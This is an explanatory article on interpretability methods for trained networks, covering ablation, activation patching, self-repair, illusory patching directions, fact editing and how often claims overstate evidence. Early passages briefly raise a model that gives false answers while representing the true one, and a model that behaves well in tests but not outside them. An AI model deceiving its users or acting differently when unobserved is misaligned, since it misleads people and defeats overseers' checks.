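# Trained neural networks as experimental subjects, and what full access to them can settle

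## What full access to a trained network consists of

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers that no programmer chose. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers until the program does some task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. The language models behind products like ChatGPT are neural networks with billions of these numbers. Because a network is a program, a researcher who has a copy can record everything that happens inside it, change any part of it and run it again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

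AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Many of its open questions concern what happens inside a network, such as whether a model that gives a false answer also represents the true one, or whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them. Complete records and unlimited experiments should help answer these questions, but how much they help depends on what the access includes and on the exact question.

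### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of units, often called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a separate number, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. For example, if a unit has inputs 3 and 4, multipliers 2 and −1, and a function that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, its output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. The multipliers are *weights*, which are set during training and then stay the same whatever input the network receives. The unit's output is an *activation*, which the network computes afresh for each input it receives.

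A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. A language model cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the network's layers, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, the program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass.

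Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a deep learning system into four components. The architecture is the arrangement of units, a function f(x; θ) of the input x and the weights θ. There is a dataset, and a task, which a loss L(θ) scores so that lower is better. The learning rule, in its simplest form, is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)).

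Here ∇L is the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each step therefore moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A *training run* starts from random weights and repeats this step many times. A single number, the *seed*, determines the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing only the seed produces different final weights. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of the run. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished network on a smaller dataset.

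All of this is visible to an experimenter in a way that the workings of a cell are not. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value. They think a theory is hard to build because the components interact in nonlinear and high-dimensional ways, and because real data have defied simple description.

### The kinds of access

The weights show which units connect and how strongly. In the small example, the weight of −1 means that the second input pushes the unit's output down. Together with the architecture, the weights determine what the network will compute on any input, though this is hard to work out from billions of numbers.

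Recording activations shows what the network computes on a chosen input. A researcher can record all units at once, over as many inputs as the available computing power allows, and look for units that respond to, for example, French text or pictures of cars.

Computing gradients shows how sensitive an output is to any number inside the network. If the example unit's first input rose from 3 to 3.1, its output would rise by 0.2, so the gradient with respect to that input is 2. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. When the first input is below 2, the unit outputs zero and the gradient is zero, but raising the input above 2 would still change the output.

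An *intervention* is a deliberate change to weights or activations to see how the output changes. An *ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input.

If a researcher can rerun a network exactly, any difference between a run with an intervention and one without it must come from the intervention. Exact reruns can fail because computers round numbers, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order can change with the number of requests a server handles together. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this as the main reason hosted language models answer identical requests differently, since the size of the batch varies with the load on the server. Engineers can remove the variation,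 but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a program for running language models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. A researcher who runs a network alone, with the same batch each time, avoids this cause of variation.

Anyone with the finished weights and the code to run them can do everything described so far. Researchers usually call this *full access*, meaning the ability to read and change any weight or activation in a network and rerun it at will. Studying the network's history requires three more kinds of access.

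Checkpoints show when in training an ability or an internal structure appeared. The training data show whether the network had already been trained on a question together with its answer, or on many examples of a behaviour that would otherwise seem to have arisen without them. Retraining with one thing changed, such as the seed or a set of documents, is the most powerful addition because it lets researchers test a guess about why the network came out as it did. It is also by far the most expensive, since it can cost as much as the original run. Companies that publish a model's weights commonly do not release the checkpoints and data, and outside assessors of unpublished models may not even get the weights. So a researcher with "full access" may be able to show how a network produces some behaviour but have no way to find out what in the training caused it.

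### The comparison with neuroscience

Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) is a well-known statement of the case for optimism. Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, studies the insides of artificial networks and lists reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. Neuroscientists get noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons over a limited number of stimuli, while researchers can record how every neuron in an artificial network responds to millions of stimuli and return to the same neurons the next day. They can also read the strengths of the network's connections directly. In a brain, those strengths would remain unknown even after the major undertaking of mapping which neurons connect to which.

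Full access also makes causal tests easier. Olah describes feature visualization, which uses gradients to adjust random noise step by step until the resulting image strongly activates a chosen neuron. If the image shows a whole dog's head, the neuron is probably not just an ear detector, because features appear in the image when they raise the activation, though the constraints that keep such images legible may also affect what appears. Ablation is trivial by laboratory standards. Olah cites an image generator that stopped drawing trees or windows when researchers ablated certain neurons, and a game-playing agent that they made unable to detect one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

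Researchers can also all study the same network. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, because the probe comes out or the animal dies, and colleagues elsewhere could never examine it. Olah and collaborators all know that unit 4c:447 of the image classifier InceptionV1 is a car detector, and they can build on each other's findings about it.

One item on the list, weight sharing, has more to do with design than with access. Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, which can cut the number of distinct neurons in early vision 10,000-fold or more. Olah compares about 1,000 neurons in InceptionV1's early vision with some 150 million in the corresponding area of the human brain, and 1,000 is few enough for people to study each one individually. Olah also mentions a moral advantage, that nobody has to weigh an animal's suffering against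 the value of the experiment, but thinks it is worth asking whether artificial networks might at some point deserve moral consideration.

Being able to gather data and run tests easily does not guarantee that the results will add up to an explanation. Four years earlier, two researchers had examined this problem using a machine whose workings were already understood.

### The microprocessor study

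In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) challenged a belief they saw among neuroscientists that the field mainly lacks data and that larger recordings would bring understanding. They applied the field's standard methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of the Atari games console. An earlier project had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator built from this wiring map gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

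Engineers can explain exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and its arithmetic unit may then add two numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A good method should lead towards a description like this.

Jonas and Kording used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as "behaviours". They damaged each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which kept it on, and checked whether the machine still drew the first frame of each game. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and damaging any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Two games failed for 200 transistors, and exactly one failed for 186. By the usual reasoning in lesion studies, some of those 186 would count as "Donkey Kong transistors".

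Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. Each transistor on the chip does a small general job, such as part of an addition, and none is specific to Donkey Kong. Whether a game fails without a given transistor depends on which operations the game needs before its first frame. The lesion result was correct about three games and one form of damage, but it doesn't show what the transistor is for.

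The recordings were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the pixel last drawn. In a brain, this pattern would suggest cells for brightness, but the chip's design shows that these transistors had no direct connection with it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those of brain tissue, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, a statistical method for inferring which region influences which, got some links right. However, it also reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator (the register that holds results) on the other registers.

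One analysis did find real features of the chip. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, some of the six matched the chip's clock and another matched the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But they knew which matches were meaningful because they had the chip's design. A researcher with full access to a trained network has no such design to check against, and could produce the same mixture of sound and spurious findings without being able to tell them apart.

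### Were the methods at fault?

One reply is that the study discredits particular methods and shows little about access. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that lesions would have been far more informative if they could also have controlled which instructions the processor was executing, and that someone who already knew about adders could have looked for them. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster sketches a better approach to the chip. Researchers would set the inputs of a single transistor and watch its output, then study a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, then move on to circuits such as an adder, and finally use the wiring map to assemble the whole. This would probably work on a processor, but Benster concedes that nobody knows what a brain's modules are, or whether they form a tidy hierarchy. Trained networks present the same difficulty.

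Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested the suspicion that damaging one part at a time is a flawed method. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a tiny network with 12 inputs and 6 possible actions that played Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. Removing one unit, neuron 0, hardly affected the score. Yet the most damaging single cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, which is also lost when the whole neuron is removed. A plausible explanation is that a malfunctioning unit can do more harm than a missing one.

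They then damaged many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. If the parts are placed in a random order and S is the set that comes before part *i*, then *i* contributes v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where v(S) is the score when only the parts in S work. The Shapley value of *i* is its average contribution over all orders, and the values of all the parts add up to the intact network's score. Neuron 0 was the most important unit in the network by this measure.

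That supports the reply, but a network with N parts has 2^N combinations of parts, so even here Fakhar and Hilgetag had to sample, using 1,000 random orders. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange of methods between neuroscience and machine learning, cites theoretical results showing that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed for a complete account of a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Better methods exist, but full access does not make it feasible to try every possible intervention.

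*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes systematically testing neuroscience methods on trained networks to find out which ones to trust. These networks resemble brains more than a processor does, and they make it harder to explain away a confusing result. In an animal, researchers can attribute such a result to an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's state, but in a fully recorded network they have to consider that the analysis has failed.

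Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, because people who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. Researchers can instead check an analysis by testing its predictions in a new experiment. Lindsay grades the outcomes from lowest to highest: no interpretable result, an intuition too vague to act on, an insight clear enough to guide an experiment, and an insight that the experiment confirms. For example, an analysis of a network that reads handwritten digits with visual noise added might split the network's activity into one part that carries the digit and another that carries the noise. If the split is right, deleting the noise part should make the network read digits better. Lindsay also wants researchers to fix the list of methods and networks beforehand and publish every result, including the failures.

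Some of the intuitions that most need this kind of test have already done poorly on it. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes how Lindsay's team found units in an image network that fired only when certain objects were present, then traced the flow of information and found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognise things.

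Other researchers still prefer systems whose mechanism is already known. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated zebrafish and scores candidate models on how well they predict its neural activity and how well they recover its built-in mechanism. The two approaches complement each other. A known mechanism allows a direct comparison, but it may be simpler than anything training produces. Lindsay's check works on the networks people care about, but a wrong explanation could happen to predict the one experiment somebody ran.

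### Four questions that access might answer

Disputes about what researchers have found inside a network often mix up questions that call for different evidence.

Running a network shows what it does on the inputs tried, and full access is more than enough for this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, so a claim that a model would never do something always goes beyond what has been tested.

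The question about the microprocessor, how it does what it does, has several parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes findings that researchers tend to treat as one. A network's activations may contain information that the network doesn't use. Researchers may know that a component affects the output without knowing what it does, and they may know what each component does without knowing how the components depend on one another. Each finding needs its own experiment, and each result depends partly on how the researcher chose to measure it.

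Full access to a network does not by itself settle whether a concept such as deception applies to it. If a model outputs a false statement while its activations encode the correct answer, two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether this is deception, because one requires an aim to mislead and the other does not. More measurements will help only once they have agreed on what would count as such an aim in a network.

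*Are other networks alike?* Everything learned about InceptionV1's car detector is a fact about one set of weights. To find out whether it holds more generally, a researcher needs other networks, and preferably the means to train them with different seeds. The answer may also depend on the level of description. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm a network used stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed.

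## What an intervention on a network shows

A network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* compares this to throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. Good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To learn what a network uses, a researcher has to change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. The results can be hard to interpret, and researchers studying the same small model have disagreed about what they mean.

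### Activation patching, step by step

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads add information from other tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of ordinary units, also adds to the list but works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is about 2.7 times as probable.

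A standard test task, indirect object identification, uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A convenient measure of the output is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report that this difference averages about 3.5 in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Activation patching takes three runs:

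1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt above and notes the output, say 3.5.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes the prompt to "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer is now "John", and saves the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
3. In the patched run, the researcher gives the model the clean prompt again but overwrites that component's activation with the saved one. The later layers compute as usual, and the output is now, for example, 1.5.

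The change, 1.5 − 3.5 = −2, is the component's *indirect effect*, the part of the input's influence that passes through that component. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define it in general as

Y(x, M(x_corrupted)) − Y(x, M(x)).

Here x is the clean prompt, M(x) is the component's activation on it, and Y(x, m) is the output when the prompt is x and the researcher sets the component to m.

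The corrupted prompt is part of this definition, so different corruptions can give different answers, both correct. Suppose a head records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The corruption above moves the repeated name from second place to first, so the head's activation changes and patching it affects the output. If the corrupted prompt is instead "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", the repeated name is still second, so the head's activation hardly changes and patching it has almost no effect.

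The measured effect of an intervention also depends on the clean prompt. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for the connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. They therefore treat a component's importance as a random quantity that depends on the pair of prompts.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by putting a clean activation into the corrupted run. If this brings back "Mary", the component is sufficient to restore the answer in that setting. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that people often then call such a component "the mechanism". That label also requires showing that the model fails without the component and that no other component could do the same job. Several explanations can pass the same patching test.

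### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Researchers can replace a component's activation with zeros (zero ablation), its average (mean ablation), or its activation on another, randomly chosen text (resampling ablation). Resampling ablation amounts to activation patching with an unrelated prompt.

Suppose a head's output varies between 9 and 11 depending on the input. Zero ablation removes both this variation and the constant 10 that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation keeps the 10. Resampling inserts the head's output on another text, such as 9.4, which is realistic but may carry misleading information from that text. Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that a zeroed head produces an activation that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Mean ablation can have the same problem,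 since a head that only outputs −1 or 1 may have a mean of 0.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) compared zero, mean and resampling ablation on heads in the last layer of a small model, Pythia-160M. A transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size before computing the logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies what remains. On the tokens where one head had contributed most, they saw this amplification in 100% of cases with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it, so someone who saw only the ablation result would conclude that the head was harmful.

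### Redundancy and self-repair

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two components, A and B, and both equal 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Someone who ablates one component at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. The Shapley value, which Fakhar and Hilgetag used for their Space Invaders network, averages each component's contribution over the orders in which the components can be added. Each gets 1/2 here, because the component added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing.

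If the output were the smaller of the two, the error would be the opposite. Removing either component would eliminate the whole output, so each would seem to be responsible for all of it.

In language models, later components can also change what they do when an earlier one is missing. Researchers call this *self-repair* and first noticed it in indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small has three main "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after all three are ablated to two later heads. These two heads normally lower the score of a name that earlier layers have already favoured. Without the name movers, earlier layers favour the right name less, so the two heads lower its score less and it recovers some of its lead. Other heads, which don't lower the right name's score in normal runs, start to raise it.

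Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text. A head's *direct effect* is the amount that its own output adds to the correct token's logit. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from the division described above, with no other component taking over.

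A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a head does nothing, because later components may compensate for its loss. Researchers can get a clearer answer by also running the ablation with those components frozen at their normal values.

### Can a patch activate a pathway the network does not use?

Redundancy can make a component look idle even though the network uses it. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described the opposite error, in which an idle part of a network looks important.

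Researchers often expect a concept to correspond to a direction in a component's activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of its units. They then patch only that direction. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p_A and p_B be the extent of the activations on prompts A and B along it. The patched activation for B is

act_B + (p_A − p_B) v,

which leaves everything perpendicular to v as it was. A method called distributed alignment search finds v by training, adjusting it until the patch changes the output in the desired way.

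Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of three hidden units whose activations are (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, which equals x. Only unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 would affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the network receives the input 1, and the activation for the input 5 is patched in along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch converts part of the difference in unit 1 into a change in unit 2, which activates a pathway that the network never uses.

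They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction to carry the order of the two names in the MLP of layer 8, which an earlier analysis of the task had found to contribute very little. Patching this direction lowered the logit difference between the names by 46.7% on average, while patching the entire MLP raised it by 8%. They then deleted the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. If the network normally used this direction, the remainder should have worked about as well, but the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, where they expected to find the information, passed the same test, with an effect of 140.7% before the deletion and 127.5% after it. An effect above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

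Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reproduced the main measurements in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* but rejected the word "illusion". Some of the variation in activations on real inputs has an effect through the later weights and some has none, so an accurate description of a representation will usually include both kinds. To show this, they applied the deletion test to unit 3 of the toy network, which both sides accept as the right answer. Deleting the ineffective part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the correct direction would also be an illusion.

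The toy example is weaker than it looks, because its calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length, whereas the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger, but it brings the output back to 5. Rescaling also does this for the misleading direction between units 1 and 2. The network has only one effective direction because it has a single output, so the deletion test cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in it. The general point about variation that later weights do not pass on does not depend on this example.

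Wu and colleagues also objected to the measure of success. The MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. When the model only slightly prefers one name, a small shift can halve the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

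The two groups agree on the numbers but disagree on whether a direction that "represents" the order of the names must be one that the network uses on ordinary prompts. If it must, the 46.7% effect of intervening on part of an MLP is a reason to doubt that the part represents the order, because intervening on the whole MLP has no such effect. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of this kind as interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

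Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. The sum is exact in the toy network, where changing the input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4. Patching unit 3 contributes 4, the misleading direction contributes 4, and the one remaining perpendicular direction contributes −4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

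Distributed alignment search often uses a training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, and Tanyel and Ayvaz show that such objectives select these parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, a direction learned this way moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole final state. They changed only the objective, so that it aimed for the effect of the full replacement. In tests across fourteen models, the learned directions then came close to that effect, so most of the excess had come from the method.

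Inside the network, they also found places where patching a learned direction had an effect but patching the whole state had no significant effect, much as in GPT-2's MLP. This comparison is a useful check that doesn't require anyone to decide first which pathways are dormant. However, patching the whole state also has no effect if two pathways that the network uses cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues considered this explanation of their own result and thought it unlikely, because such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

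### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

A similar dispute concerns weights. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find where a model holds a fact, and ROME, a way to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates tracing with a prompt about the Space Needle's city. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which falls to 0.001 when researchers add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". They then restore the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns. ROME alters the weights of one MLP layer so that the model completes a prompt with a chosen falsehood. Meng and colleagues edited early-to-middle layers because the average tracing effects were largest there, and the edits worked.

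Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicts which layer to edit for a particular fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could reproduce. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

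One reason for caution is that ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They studied only two models and short English statements of fact, so other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

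Their suggested explanation is that information builds up over many layers, and an edit in one layer can override what the others supply. Tracing would then show where the information travels in a normal run, while editing would show where a change can take effect, and these can be different places. They still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject's name is important, and ROME's edits do work better there on average.

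Makelov and colleagues proposed, more specifically, that an edit could work by opening a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't hold the fact, because patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change that ROME makes. Wu and colleagues replied that the supporting experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may do no more than produce one answer.

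Researchers can edit a fact in a model at a location other than where it appears to be stored. This finding has held up better than any explanation of it. In 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* presented it as one of many cases in which neural networks defy intuition. The finding matters for attempts to remove knowledge from a model because, if edits work by overriding stored information, a model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information that produced it.

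### Matched controls for ablations

Huang's October 2026 study began with an audit of existing code for ablating attention heads. A transformer combines the outputs of all the heads in a layer through a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. The code set a slice of the numbers to zero after the outputs had been combined. By then every number contained contributions from all the heads, so the code did not ablate any particular head.

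Huang compared the faulty code with a corrected version on a copying task. In this task, GPT-2 small reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, the two versions' results had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

The choice of score can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's addition problems right. No ablation can lower an accuracy of zero, so by this measure every head would seem irrelevant to arithmetic. Accuracy on the copying task was 99.5%, and removing a head there could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the log probability the model gave the right answer, which can change in both cases.

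To find out whether the top heads were special, Huang chose five using half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of these sets had as large an average effect as the chosen five.

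The heads clearly matter for copying, as some of Jonas and Kording's transistors did for Donkey Kong, but that doesn't show they are specific to it. Huang therefore ablated the same heads on the addition problems. The damage to copying exceeded the damage to arithmetic by 0.139, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets of heads. The p-value, based on how often random sets had at least as large an excess, was 0.078. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the excess shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the selected heads passed this test (p = 0.001). The GPT-2 heads may therefore be useful for many tasks, which would be unsurprising because four of the five are in the first two layers.

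Huang used only zero ablation and a single division of the prompts. The controls also protect mainly against false positives, so a head with a good backup would still rank low and never reach the comparison.

### How often claims go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often published claims about the insides of models go further than the methods behind them. In a pilot study from February 2026, they examined 186 claims in 50 papers from 2021 to 2026. They placed each method and each claim on a three-step scale:

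- *Association* means that two things occur together, as when a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can read a property from them.
- *Intervention* means that changing one thing changes another on average, as in activation patching.
- *Counterfactual* claims concern what would have happened in a particular case. The coding scheme also put claims of necessity and uniqueness here, along with words such as "encodes", "stores" and "the circuit".

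Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supported (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Most of these were one step too high, typically because they described a patching result as if it were a complete mechanism. In 12.4% of all cases the gap was two steps, for example when a paper used a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something.

Language models did most of the coding of claims. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations under human oversight, and seven models, including another run of Claude Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims independently. People did only tasks such as defining the scale and checking 43 claims against the original papers, and 84% of those claims needed no correction. The seven models' estimates of the share of overstated claims ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Their agreement on claim strength was 0.56, where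 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The researchers also did not select the papers by a formal sampling scheme, so the share of overstated claims may be different in the field as a whole.

The result depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. The coders scored claims such as "may encode" as if they had no hedge, and counted "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even where the authors might have meant only the circuit they had found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the claims whose gap rested entirely on such conventions, the share fell to 47%. Their own usage is inconsistent too, since their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an *association*. They say that the study does not show the underlying findings to be unreliable. It is better evidence that researchers lack a settled vocabulary for the strength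 of a causal claim, so a reader can easily mistake a patching result for a full explanation.

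## Why complete data can fit several explanations

If two numbers add up to 10, measuring their sum more precisely will not reveal whether they are 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or some other pair. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation of how a neural network does something is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the accepted criteria. Anyone who writes about "the circuit" for a task assumes that there is only one such explanation. If that assumption is wrong, two researchers with full access to the same network could reach different explanations without either making a mistake.

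Full access removes one source of ambiguity. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way when measured after a fixed delay. A researcher can't tell them apart with any number of these measurements, but can by recording a single interior unit, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. But a researcher who has recorded every unit must still decide which description of the recordings is right, and several may fit.

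### Two ways to search for an explanation

An explanation of a network's behaviour usually consists of an algorithm and a claim about where in the network it runs. Nobody can try every algorithm in every part of a large network, so researchers start with either a candidate algorithm or a candidate location.

Many start with the location. They look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret what its components do. To check a circuit C, they switch off or hold constant everything outside it and compare its answers with those of the full network. *Circuit error* is the share of inputs on which the answers differ:

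error(C) = (1/|X|) Σ 1[f_C(x) ≠ f(x)].

Here X is the set of inputs, f(x) is the full network's answer to x, and f_C(x) is the circuit's. 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and search the network for activations that behave like its variables. The theory behind this approach is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. The usual test is a form of activation patching. Suppose the algorithm A has a variable v, and a researcher thinks that the activation h holds it. The researcher runs both on a base input x, but sets v and h to the values they take on a donor input x′. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of N such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give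 the same answer:

IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ, h ← h(xᵢ′)) = A(xᵢ, v ← v(xᵢ′))].

Distributed alignment search uses training to make this score as high as possible.

### Two algorithms for XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is a function of two inputs, a and b, which can each be 0 or 1. The result is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. At least two formulas compute it:

- the exclusion formula, (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
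- the two-case formula, (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | Exclusion result | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | Two-case result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas agree on all four input pairs, but their intermediate steps differ. The steps of the exclusion formula have the same values when only a is 1 as when only b is 1. The steps of the two-case formula differ between those two pairs, but they have the same values when a and b are both 0 as when both are 1.

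Even interventions may not settle which formula a network uses. For example, a network could have three hidden units. The first two copy the inputs, so h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and h₃ is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output is h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, and any value above 0.5 counts as 1. Removing any one of these units makes the network fail, so there is only one circuit.

We can fit the exclusion formula to this network by letting h₁ and h₂ together stand for "a OR b" and h₃ stand for "a AND b". With (1, 0) as the base input and (1, 1) as the donor, swapping in the donor's value of "a AND b" changes the formula's answer from 1 to 0. Swapping in the donor's h₃ likewise changes the network's output from 1 to 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0. All the other swaps also match, so the IIA is 100%.

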